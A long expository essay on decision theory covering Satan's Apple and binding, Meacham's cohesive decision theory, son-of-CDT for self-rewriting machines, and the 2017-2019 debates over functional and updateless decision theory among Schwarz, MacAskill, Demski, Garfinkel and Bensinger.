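A causal decision theorist can also end up worse off without any predictor. In an example from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within an hour. She stays in the Garden of Eden unless she takes infinitely many pieces. Meacham assigns the pieces values of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for Eve, and expulsion a value of −10.

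Suppose Eve is sure that her choice about one piece will not influence her choices about the others. If she is going to take infinitely many other pieces, she will lose the Garden anyway and might as well have this one. If she is going to take only finitely many others, one more does no harm. So she should take the first piece, and the same reasoning applies to every later piece. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. She would have had 0 if she had refused every piece, and about 0.999 if she had stopped after ten.

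Resolving at the start to stop after a million pieces doesn't help Eve, because when the next piece arrives she can change her mind, and taking it is still better for her than refusing it. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, accept that rationality requires her to get herself expelled. To make this easier to believe, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on Eve's behalf. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so the best he can do for Eve is to accept piece 37.

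Eve would be safe if she could bind herself, that is, commit irrevocably to a plan. She could then commit to taking exactly a million pieces. No number is best, because one more piece is always better, but any large number is nearly as good as any other. The commitment would have to be extremely reliable, because if Eve still had an independent one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

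Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that rational people may be "punished, not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also reject the suggestion that Eve's choices are irrational as a series even though each is rational by itself. They argue that people face their choices one at a time, and that a rule about the whole series would give Eve no motive to refuse any particular piece.

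Eve's case is an exception to Parfit's claim that the self-interest theory can't be directly self-defeating for one person. She always takes the better of her two options but does worse than if she had never done so. The exception depends on her making infinitely many choices.

### Meacham against the binding defence

Meacham calls the defence of Eve's theory the Binding Principle. According to this principle, if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He defines a comprehensive strategy as a function that assigns an available act to every decision problem an agent might face, where a decision problem consists of her probabilities, utilities and options. An agent can bind herself if at every point she has, for each comprehensive strategy, an extra option that leads to the same outcome as following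 that strategy would have.

Binding in this sense means having more options, not more willpower. Willpower would not help Eve as long as she chooses by causal decision theory. The plan that agrees with the theory is to take every piece, and if she stuck to a different plan, she would no longer be choosing by the theory.

The same definitions give a precise version of Skyrms's question. A decision theory is self-recommending for an agent if the strategies that describe its followers are among the best by its own measure. Meacham considers only agents who expect to learn in the normal way, keep the same values and stick to the theory. This excludes some cases in which no sensible theory would pass. For example, a person who knows she will forget how a coin landed may do better to settle her future bets now, even if her theory will make the best use of whatever she remembers.

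Even for these agents, neither theory always recommends itself. Evidential decision theory fails to do so in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, because a strategy of taking only one box, whatever the agent sees, has a higher evidential expected utility than the strategy the theory's followers carry out. Causal decision theory fails to do so in Satan's Apple, because taking the first 100 pieces and no more has a higher causal expected utility than taking them all. If the agents can bind themselves, both theories recommend themselves.

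Causal decision theorists may regret adopting the principle. An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself will commit to one box before she sees inside, and to the Yankees before the predictor speaks, so the two cases meant to show that evidential decision theorists sometimes end up poor no longer count against their theory. But if the predictor in the original Newcomb's problem makes her forecast before the agent is born, a causal decision theorist cannot influence it, even by binding herself. She therefore takes both boxes and gets $1,000, and one-boxers can still object that her theory leaves her poorer than they are.

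Causal decision theory does recommend itself in that last case. No strategy she adopts will influence the forecast, so the theory ranks two-boxing $1,000 above one-boxing. A theory can therefore recommend itself even though its followers do badly, if it treats the cause of their poor results as outside their control.

Meacham thinks the Binding Principle is false, and his argument draws on an earlier dispute about a case called Death in Damascus. A man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city a reliable forecast said he would choose. As soon as he settles on one city, causal decision theory favours the other. Some philosophers replied that he could toss a coin, which would give him an even chance of surviving if Death couldn't predict how it would land. Meacham objects that a man with such a coin is in a different situation, and that the theory still has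 to deal with the man who doesn't have one. Likewise, the fact that Eve would do well if she had more options doesn't justify the advice a theory gives her in the situation she is in. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody thinks that a decision theory may give bad advice to everyone who isn't omniscient.

He accepts a weaker principle, that a bad result is not a fault in a theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. This doesn't excuse causal decision theory, because Meacham describes a rule that avoids the result without binding. His cohesive decision theory requires an agent to perform whichever act belongs to the comprehensive strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated with her initial probabilities. If no strategy is best, she may follow one whose expected utility is extremely close to the upper limit. If Eve follows this rule, she may stop after some large number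 of pieces without having bound herself.

Meacham admits that his rule has odd results. Its evidential version recommends that an agent take only one box even when she can see $1 million in one and $1,000 in the other. It also recommends that an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere at the local bar go there, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even though she believes she will probably start drinking once she arrives. When Eve stops, she passes up a piece of apple that would have made her better off whatever she did about the other pieces. Gauthier had accepted the same kind of loss when he called it rational for the stranded driver to pay. Meacham's rule shows that Eve can avoid expulsion, but a causal decision theorist can still doubt that stopping is rational.

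In a footnote, Meacham remarks that decision theory, as he understands it, is an account of which acts people ought to perform, not of how they ought to reason when deciding. This makes the problem in Satan's Apple different from the one Bales dealt with. Bales could say that utilitarianism is a bad method because people calculate badly, but that it may still be the right standard. Eve's loss doesn't depend on bad calculation. If she had never heard of causal decision theory and took every piece out of habit, her acts would conform to it perfectly and she would still lose the Garden. So the defence that a criterion need not be a good procedure doesn't apply to her. A causal decision theorist has to say instead that the theory assesses single acts, and that a series of right acts may be a bad series.

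### Son-of-CDT

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, apply Skyrms's question to machines that can rewrite their own programs. They argue that a machine that starts with causal decision theory would replace it with another flawed theory, so programmers can't rely on an intelligent machine to find the right decision theory for them.

Suppose such a machine will play a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the machine can rewrite itself before the copying, it will make itself cooperate, because the copy will inherit the change and the machine expects 2 instead of 1. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, its choice can't affect what the copy does. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is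 worth 2p + 1, so the machine leaves its program alone. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

In general, the machine will rewrite itself to follow whatever policy has the best causal results as judged at the moment of the change. The new program is often called son-of-CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that it takes one box if the predictor examined it after the change, but two if she based her forecast on the original program. dxu, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, adds that in the second case it takes two boxes even if she could foresee the change.

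Suppose the machine will face Newcomb's problem twice, once with a forecast made before the change and once with a forecast made after it. Causal decision theory then ranks son-of-CDT above a simpler successor that always takes one box. Both can expect $990,000 from the problem with the later forecast. In the problem with the earlier forecast, the opaque box is full with some probability p that the change can't influence, so the simpler successor can expect p × $1,000,000, and son-of-CDT, which takes both boxes, can expect $1,000 more.

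Soares and Fallenstein show how someone could exploit this. In their retro blackmail problem, a researcher has a copy of a wealthy machine's original program and has written a virus that would cost the machine and the researcher $150 million each. The researcher can release the virus and then demand $100 million to deactivate it, but will do so only if confident that the machine will pay. After the researcher obtains the program but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the machine can rewrite itself so that it will never pay.

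The researcher uses the original program to predict what the machine will do, including whether it will rewrite itself. Rewriting itself now can't change that prediction, so the machine compares its losses with the prediction held fixed.

| | The researcher releases the virus | The researcher does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewrites itself to refuse** | $150 million | $0 |
| **Stays as it is and pays** | $100 million | $0 |

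Keeping its program unchanged never costs the machine more than rewriting itself to refuse payment, and it saves $50 million if the researcher releases the virus. If the machine is certain that the researcher will release the virus, it would even give up $49 million to avoid the rewrite. The researcher can work this out from the original program, and so releases the virus and collects the money. A machine whose original program would have led it to rewrite itself would have lost nothing. Son-of-CDT also pays if the researcher's copy of the program predates the change to son-of-CDT.

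A two-boxer can answer as Gibbard and Harper did, by saying that the researcher penalizes machines for being rational, and that paying is still right once the virus is out. That may be a good defence of the criterion, but it doesn't help a programmer decide what to build. If she decides before the researcher has anything to base a prediction on, causal decision theory itself implies that she should build a machine that refuses. But if the researcher has already predicted her design, for example from her earlier work, then according to causal decision theory the design can't affect whether the virus comes, and she should build a machine that pays.

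## Functional decision theory and the charge of confusing two questions, 2017 to 2019

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, implies that the machine facing the released virus should refuse to pay, as a programmer with enough notice would have built it to do. An agent who follows FDT acts as she would have committed herself to act, given the chance, so she gains nothing by binding or rewriting herself beforehand. Critics replied that this confuses the best way of making decisions with the standard for whether a decision is right.

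### Choosing the output of a function

In functional decision theory, a decision is the output of a mathematical function that takes in an agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. The agent considers what would happen if the function returned each available act, and performs the act with the best results.

Other systems may compute the same function. Working calculators in Paris and Tokyo both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048. Neither influences the other, but anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently has to imagine both displays changing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that systems which compute the same function subjunctively depend on it. Correlation alone does not create this dependence. Both calculators might happen to be pink, but if the owner in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent is like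 another calculator working on the same sum, so her forecast subjunctively depends on the agent's decision function.

The rules of CDT and FDT differ in what the agent imagines changing:

CDT: argmax E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT: argmax E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is her probabilities, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets one variable to a chosen value, updates everything that depends on it, and leaves the rest alone. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist sets her physical act, which leaves the predictor's forecast unchanged, while a functional decision theorist sets the output of her decision function, which changes the forecast too. The functional decision theorist therefore values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, as an evidential decision theorist does.

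FDT and EDT give different answers in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer. An agent would get $1,000 worth of pleasure from smoking and values escaping cancer at $1,000,000. Under EDT she should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under CDT she should smoke, because abstaining can't remove the lesion. FDT gives the same answer as CDT, since the cancer doesn't depend on the output of her decision function. Gibbard and Harper had argued that a rational agent can't consistently both take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke, and FDT was meant to show that she can.

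The rules also treat observations differently. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and a predictor with 99% accuracy puts $1,000,000 in the first only if the agent is expected to leave the $1,000 in the second when she sees the first one full. The agent sees the million. Under CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes. A functional decision theorist asks what would follow if her function returned "one box" when given the sight of a full box. She would get $1,000,000 in 99% of cases and find the first box empty and take the $1,000 in the rest, for an average of $990,010. If the function returned "both boxes", the average would be 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million.

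*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presents FDT as a rival to CDT and EDT in the theory of rational action. A draft of the paper has the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", but a footnote adds that FDT tells agents which actions to perform, not which algorithm to have. The draft's main new case adds a third option to Death in Damascus. A traveller who values escaping Death at $1,000 can stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free, or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where the dead get a conversation with the gods that she values at $1,501. Dying on Olympus is therefore worth $500 to her, and surviving there −$1. Wherever Death is waiting, either city is better for her than Olympus, so by any standard version of CDT she should not climb. But Death never errs, so she gets nothing in either city and $500 on the mountain, and by FDT she should climb.

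Levinstein does not accept FDT himself, according to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a critical essay of 2026.

### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares gave several reasons for leaving the $1,000 beside the full transparent box, and thought the others got their force from one they called the argument from utility. The predictor will almost always show a full box to followers of FDT and an empty one to followers of CDT and EDT, so followers of FDT get more of what they want. Everyone, whatever theory they hold, should therefore be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares thought it would be strange if another theory were correct, because a loving parent might then have to hide the decision theory textbooks so that the daughter didn't learn the truth and do worse because of it.

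Parfit's Satan example is a situation of this kind, and he thought it was possible. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of action endorses. Someone who uses the word that way will find the hidden textbooks absurd. Parfit didn't use it that way, so the parent's predicament doesn't refute him.

Yudkowsky and Soares recognized that a predictor could reward any theory, for instance by rewarding agents who always pick the act that comes first in the alphabet. They therefore limited their claim to what they called fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test because the predictor doesn't care why anyone takes one box. They knew of no fair problem in which FDT does worse than a rival, but admitted that they had no formal definition of fairness.

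In Yudkowsky and Soares's blackmail case, a blackmailer has a secret whose release would cost her and her victim $1 million each. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day, and she starts it only if she expects him to pay. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. People who refuse then lose an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900, while those who pay are always blackmailed and lose $1,000. Under FDT the victim should therefore refuse, even after he has received the blackmail letter and refusing will cost him $1 million. If her error rate were above 0.1%, he should pay.

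### Schwarz's referee report

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He thinks someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 should obviously pay. Under FDT the victim should refuse, because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

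Schwarz also doubted that followers of FDT do better than followers of CDT. Among people who have already received the threat, CDT's followers do far better. FDT's followers do better only if one also counts how rarely they are threatened. Schwarz agreed that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count this. But he thought a better test of a decision theory is how well it does across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. He also could not find a neutral definition of fairness by which FDT always wins. Two-boxers can say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, since the outcome depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent can't influence.

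In one of Schwarz's cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children, so people who follow FDT in this situation live worse lives than those who follow CDT. FDT does better here only if the comparison includes the chance of never having existed, but anyone facing the choice already exists.

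Schwarz proposed a different way to build agents who resist blackmail. If a causal decision theorist is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, refusing is the right act by CDT. Similarly, prisoners who care about each other's sentences will stay silent. This approach changes what the agents want, so it doesn't help a programmer whose machine has to pursue a fixed goal.

His objection to the theory itself was that its central supposition is impossible. If a function returns "one box" for a certain input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. When mathematicians suppose a falsehood, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that method, if the function returned "both boxes", the opaque box would be empty and would also hold a million. Yudkowsky and Soares had acknowledged that they lacked a theory of such suppositions,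 but pointed out that people reason about them anyway.

### What "more utility" means

William MacAskill made the charge of confusion explicit in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2019. He collected the places where Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT gets more utility, and found that they mean several things. Sometimes they compare agents who follow different theories, and sometimes they average an agent's results over repeated encounters with one problem. Elsewhere they mean expected utility (without saying when to calculate it), results in a class of fair problems, or results in possible worlds other than the agent's own.

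In the blackmail case, refusing does better on average among everyone the blackmailer considers, but paying does better among those who have received the letter, so the answer depends on which group is meant.

MacAskill thought the most common meaning was the utility an agent would get over her life if she ran the theory. On that meaning, FDT answers the question of which decision procedure is best. If an act is right because the best procedure produces it, FDT assesses acts indirectly, as Hooker's rule-consequentialism does. CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness that assess acts directly. So on MacAskill's reading FDT is "not playing the same game", and it makes little sense to compare the three as rivals.

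He added that the best procedure depends on the world. In a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, a parent should want her daughter to follow any other theory. If a long-dead predictor has filled the boxes and the parent doesn't know their contents, she should hope her daughter is a one-boxer, but if she has looked inside, she should hope her daughter takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares can dismiss the first case as unfair, but in the second the parent's hopes change with her information while the daughter's problem stays the same. So it's unclear whose hopes are supposed to identify the correct theory.

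MacAskill also thought that none of the three theories would be the best decision procedure, since nobody has time to follow them. Yudkowsky and Soares had said that they studied ideal agents because they expected limited versions of them to have similar strengths and weaknesses. They gave little evidence for this, and Russell and Subramanian's work on bounded optimality shows that methods may rank differently when time is limited. The objection succeeds against FDT as a decision procedure but not as a criterion of rightness, because CDT and EDT are just as hard to calculate.

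### Bomb

MacAskill also argued that FDT gives a terrible verdict about a single act. An agent, who is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion predictions, put the bomb in Left because she expected the agent to take Right. If she had expected the agent to take Left, she would have put no bomb there. Under FDT, the agent should take Left.

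According to CDT and EDT she should take Right and pay the $100, but according to FDT she should take Left and burn. Suppose she would give up $10 billion to avoid this death. If her decision function returns "Left" when she sees a bomb, she will almost certainly never see one, and her expected loss is $10¹⁰ × 10⁻²⁴, or $10⁻¹⁴. If it returns "Right", she will almost certainly lose $100. Returning "Left" is therefore better unless she values escaping the fire at more than $10²⁶.

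This assumes that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a 2026 essay, stipulates this in its clearer version of the case. If the predictor instead forecast what she would do on seeing an empty Left box, she could plan to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds the bomb, and FDT would not require her to burn.

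MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. When an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each act will yield, she should choose the act that yields the most. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this principle, because expected utility is needed only under uncertainty.

The principle is very plausible, but it isn't neutral. Under it, Parfit's driver shouldn't pay once he is home, so anyone persuaded by Gauthier has already rejected it. In the discussion under MacAskill's critique, a MIRI employee gave a case with lower stakes. A good predictor offers an agent a bet on a fair coin, in which the agent wins $2 if she calls it correctly and owes $1 if she doesn't. Nobody enforces the debt, but the predictor pays a winner only if it predicts that she would have paid had she lost. An agent who pays her debts can expect to gain 0.5 × $2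 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 from each bet, while one who doesn't pay can expect to gain nothing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who has just lost should keep her dollar.

### Demski's standard

Abram Demski answered the charge of vagueness in the same discussion. He took FDT to be an umbrella term for a family of theories, and thought the idea was clearer in an older relative, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai had proposed on LessWrong in 2009. An agent who follows UDT picks a policy, which assigns an act to each thing she might observe, and judges policies by the probabilities she had before observing anything. "More utility" then means more expected utility by the prior probabilities that define the decision problem.

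MacAskill had seen a version of this answer in draft, and replied with an example about choosing a sandwich. His prior was that he preferred avocado to hummus, but he has since tasted both and found that he prefers hummus. He should obviously choose hummus, even though avocado has the higher expected utility by his prior.

Demski answered that the sandwich objection compares acts when it should compare policies. Suppose he has a prior probability of 70% that he will prefer avocado to hummus, and the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other 4. Always choosing avocado has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. Choosing whichever tastes better has an expected utility of 10, so the best policy by his prior is to choose hummus if he finds he prefers it. The objection therefore fails, because an agent who judges by her prior can still learn from experience. She departs from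 ordinary learning only when what she would do after one observation affects what happens in other cases, as it does when someone is predicting her.

Demski compared the agent in Bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and then complained that the bet was irrational. He also held that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, since that process determines the probabilities by which to judge them. The gambling comparison supports having the policy, but the gambler has already lost her stake, whereas the agent looking at the bomb can still save her life for $100. A closer comparison would be a gambler who can still leave without paying, and the dispute is over whether she ought to pay.

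Demski's standard is clear, at least for a single agent whose possible situations can be drawn as a tree. He granted that the 2017 paper should have included such a setting. MacAskill's complaint that "more utility" had no fixed meaning therefore applies to the paper but not to UDT. The standard also concerns the best response to one situation, so it doesn't matter that nobody could use the theory all day.

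### Global CDT

MacAskill thought people could keep what is attractive in FDT without accepting its verdicts on acts. His global CDT, the counterpart of global consequentialism, evaluates acts, characters and rules by causal expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect, while the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because others can tell what she is like. He calls the act of cooperating irrational and the disposition behind it rational, as Parfit does in the case of Kate.

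*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objects that global CDT doesn't cover bets the agent did not foresee. If she has never thought about bets like the one on the coin, and hears of it only after she has lost, she can no longer do anything to win the $2. No disposition she could adopt now has effects that favour paying. An updateless agent pays because she still judges by the prior. A global causal decision theorist can accept not paying, just as she accepts two-boxing when the prediction has already been made.

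Demski pointed out that on MacAskill's view one can also assess the output of an algorithm for a given input. That output influences both the agent's act and the simulation the predictor ran, so by global CDT the best output in Bomb is "Left", although the best act is still to take Right. MacAskill can accept both judgments, as he does in the prisoner's dilemma, but the agent can't act on both.

MacAskill was therefore wrong that FDT doesn't compete with CDT and EDT. An agent in front of the bomb has to choose one of the two boxes, and FDT gives a different answer from the other two theories about which choice is right. His charge does hold against the argument from utility, which compares the results of policies and so can't by itself settle which act is right. To get from the best policy to the right act, Yudkowsky and Soares need the premise that Gauthier needed and Parfit denied, that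 an act is right if it comes from the best disposition. Demski openly accepts this premise. He holds that the best decision procedures should follow the best policies and that the best policies should take the best actions, and therefore that distinguishing these levels carefully only makes the argument clearer.

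## Two principles that cannot both hold: the exchange of 2019

Two months after MacAskill posted his critique, the argument continued on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Shlegeris (2019), in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, took questions about his work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One reader had heard the philosopher Hilary Greaves say that functional and updateless decision theory lacked the rigour of the older theories, and asked whether academic experts were sceptical of the two newer ones. Shlegeris replied that he had read the critics and found them unpersuasive, though he thought it was always tricky to disagree with the obvious experts. He was somewhat reassured that Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, thought the two groups were mostly asking different questions.

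Christiano's remarks appear in *christiano decision theory excerpt*, a transcript on LessWrong. He thought even causal decision theorists would advise against building an AI that uses causal decision theory, because building one would have bad consequences. He said that once people discuss how to build an AI, everyone more or less agrees that it should be updateless, though they still differ over which questions are interesting and how to use words like "right".

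Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford who had some sympathy for CDT, agreed that he wouldn't build such a machine. He explained why with a notation that separates criteria (R) from procedures (P):

- R_CDT is the claim that a decision is rational only if it would cause the largest expected increase in value.
- P_CDT is the procedure of taking only those actions that R_CDT classes as rational.
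- R_UDT is the claim that an action is rational only if it would have been chosen by whichever procedure would produce the most expected value if an agent followed it consistently over a lifetime.

R_CDT is a claim that can be true or false, like the claim that utilitarianism is correct. P_CDT is a decision process, like tossing a coin, and can be useful or harmful but not true. Garfinkel suspected that philosophers who write about CDT mostly mean R_CDT, while AI safety researchers mostly mean P_CDT.

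Rob Bensinger of MIRI denied that his colleagues were talking about procedures. He said they cared mainly about the criterion, which was partly why Yudkowsky and Soares had called their theory functional rather than algorithmic. A function is defined by its outputs, however an agent arrives at them. An FDT agent can therefore cooperate with anyone whose choices match FDT's in the relevant dilemmas, whatever computation produced them. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz had similarly taken the theory's defenders to judge patterns of behaviour by how good they are for the agent. If Bensinger was right, FDT's defenders accept something like R_UDT. Garfinkel agreed that philosophers should care a great deal about whether R_UDT is true.

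### A million dollars in plain sight

Garfinkel argued that R_CDT and R_UDT each violate a principle that people find attractive:

- **Don't Make Things Worse:** if a decision would definitely make things worse, it is not rational to take it.
- **No Self-Effacement:** if a criterion implies that it is rational to commit to a procedure, then that procedure produces only rational decisions.

Garfinkel's Don't Make Things Worse is very close to MacAskill's Guaranteed Payoffs. Garfinkel concluded that no criterion can satisfy both of his principles, and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows why.

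The payoffs are the same as in the original problem. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and she puts the million in the large box only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 after seeing the million there.

Suppose that a criterion satisfies Don't Make Things Worse. The conflict then takes three steps:

1. The agent sees the million. If she leaves the $1,000, she is certain to end up $1,000 poorer than if she takes it. So by this criterion, it is irrational to leave it.
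2. A week earlier, before the predictor studies her, the agent can choose a procedure. Always taking both boxes has an expected value of $11,000, while leaving the $1,000 whenever the large box is full has one of $990,010. So it is rational to commit to the procedure of leaving it.
3. That procedure will almost certainly lead her to leave $1,000 that she can see, which is irrational by step 1. So the criterion violates No Self-Effacement.

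R_CDT is a criterion of this kind. R_UDT avoids the conflict by counting it as rational to leave the $1,000, which violates Don't Make Things Worse.

Step 2 depends on a premise that isn't part of either principle: under the criterion, whether to adopt a procedure depends on the expected results of adopting it. Someone could reject this premise and hold that a procedure is worth adopting only if every decision it produces is rational. The agent would then turn down an expected $979,010 in order never to make an irrational choice. A causal decision theorist can't reject the premise, because adopting a procedure is an act with effects like any other.

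If the predictor never errs, the premise isn't needed. Committing to take both boxes then yields $1,000 for certain when the agent could have had $1,000,000 for certain, so Don't Make Things Worse already forbids it. But FDT's defenders have a different reply in this case. Bensinger pointed out that nobody can take both boxes from an infallible predictor and leave with $1,001,000, and he didn't think agents should aim at outcomes the problem rules out. He could therefore deny that an agent who leaves the $1,000 has made things worse. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, some people do leave with $1,001,000.

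### How much self-effacement counts

Garfinkel also set out the case against R_CDT to show which step relies on No Self-Effacement. Agents who implement P_CDT can expect less utility over their lives than agents who implement certain other procedures. Agents should implement the procedure that will give them the most utility, so they should not implement P_CDT. The conclusion that R_CDT is false also requires No Self-Effacement, the premise that a criterion can't be true if agents should not implement the matching procedure. Without that premise, a person can consistently accept R_CDT and train herself to leave the $1,000.

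Garfinkel thought self-effacement was some evidence against R_CDT, but weaker than the evidence that Don't Make Things Worse provides against R_UDT. He compared R_CDT to utilitarianism, which many people regard as self-effacing because calculating the effects of each act takes a lot of effort and because others often react badly to people who reason in a utilitarian way. Few philosophers think self-effacement refutes utilitarianism.

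Only his point about other people's reactions applies to the transparent boxes. The agent calculates correctly and without effort, but does badly because the predictor responds to the kind of agent she is. Railton's demon, who punishes humanity for not being Kantian, is a closer parallel than the harried utilitarian, and Railton didn't think the demon refuted consequentialism either. The comparison with ethics therefore supports Garfinkel, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks Railton was wrong about the demon.

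Bensinger answered that a general policy of not making things worse leads to worse outcomes. R_CDT itself recommends switching to son-of-CDT, which will sometimes decline to take a visible $1,000. A causal decision theorist who switches has given up the feature that made her theory appealing, and Bensinger thought she would still do worse than followers of UDT. He asked why she wouldn't simply adopt UDT.

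Garfinkel replied that he had never found the elegance of a procedure very relevant to whether the criterion that recommends it is correct. He also questioned whether son-of-CDT does worse than FDT. By definition, son-of-CDT is the procedure whose adoption would cause the largest expected gain. Ranking FDT above it requires counting benefits that the agent's choice of procedure doesn't cause, and R_CDT and its rivals disagree about whether to count them.

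The commenter ESRogs tried to weaken the intuition behind Don't Make Things Worse. He suggested it sounds just as plausible that a rational person would not take a decision that definitely makes things worse, or that taking one is not good policy. A causal decision theorist has to reject the second version, since she recommends a policy of leaving the $1,000. If people's intuition doesn't distinguish these versions from the original principle, R_CDT gets only part of its support.

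Garfinkel's own intuition distinguished them. He imagined a variant of Bomb in which a predictor, wrong about once in a trillion times, puts a million dollars in a box if he expects the agent to open it and a bomb if he doesn't. It seemed reasonable to Garfinkel to take a pill that would make him open the box whatever he saw, since this would almost guarantee him the million. But it seemed deeply irrational to him to look at the bomb, want to live, and open the box anyway. Parfit had likewise approved of the safe owner's taking the drug and called the behaviour that followed irrational. Many people will share both reactions, but the example can't persuade anyone who thinks that a person with good reason to take the pill also has good reason to open the box.

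### Success-first decision theory

Bensinger also appealed to a tradition within academic philosophy. Greene uses the name "success-first" for decision theories that aim to connect rationality more closely with success, rather than to defend a particular account of expected utility. He includes the theories of Gauthier, Meacham and Edward McClennen, whose "resolute chooser" keeps to a plan because she resolved on it when it was her best option. Greene grants that false beliefs, limited abilities and bad luck can stop people from getting what they want, but he finds it odd to regard rationality as another obstacle. He thinks that among people with the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the most rational should tend to do best.

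His method owes something to Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails and offered them a prize if a partner in another room gave the same answer. In standard game theory the two answers are equally good and players should choose at random, which wins half the time. In practice a large majority answer "heads". If 80% do, two strangers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). No axiom of rational choice favours heads, but Schelling held that the best rule people can find is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

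Greene applies the same idea to single acts. On the version he favours, the rational act is the one recommended by a decision theory that produces the best results in the problem at hand. This is a criterion of rightness, so it supports Bensinger's claim that R_CDT has a real rival. Greene also defines a fair test, which Yudkowsky and Soares had not done. In a fair test, the conditions for reward or punishment do not essentially refer to the theory the agent uses. A demon who kills causal decision theorists is therefore unfair, but Newcomb's predictor is fair because she responds to the choice she expects. Greene compares the demon to someone who poisons every patient taking a certain flu treatment, which would not show whether the treatment works.

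However, Greene's approach supports FDT only partly. He counts the causal effects of employing a theory, so he starts the experiment when the agent can first adopt one. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, the agent's choice of theory cannot influence the contents of the box. Greene says that comparing winnings there would measure whatever produced the agents, not how rationally they decide. Under FDT the agent should still take one box. Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable problem, whereas Bensinger thought there was a strong case that UDT outperforms both CDT and EDT, as far as any theory can outperform others.

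Bensinger wanted to compare theories by the utility their followers actually get on average, because the theories disagree about what expected utility is. Garfinkel objected that judging by actual results would reward gamblers who take bad bets and get lucky. Averaging over many agents removes most of the luck, but the result still depends on which agents one counts, as in the blackmail case. One-boxers do far better on average among all agents who face the transparent boxes, but two-boxers get $1,000 more among those who see the million.

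In a later post, Jesse Clifton and a coauthor argued that the advice to pick the theory that wins can't settle the dispute between CDT, EDT and theories like FDT without added principles that are not about winning. Everyone can agree that it is bad to take a series of actions that is certain to be worse than another. Arguments from sure loss therefore show that an agent should behave as if she had some set of probabilities and utilities, but they don't show which procedure she should use to decide.

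### Which agents to build

If Christiano was right, this dispute matters little to an engineer. Garfinkel at first agreed. R_CDT and R_UDT both seem to recommend building machines that would leave behind the $1,000 in plain sight, so he saw no pressing need for AI safety researchers to settle which criterion is correct.

He became less sure as the discussion went on. Suppose an engineer is building twin machines that will play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. The engineer wants both machines to do well, so by either criterion she should make them cooperate. But by R_CDT, someone who has just come into existence as one of the twins should commit to defecting, because nothing she does can change the other twin. By R_UDT she should cooperate, since twins who follow that policy do better than twins who defect.

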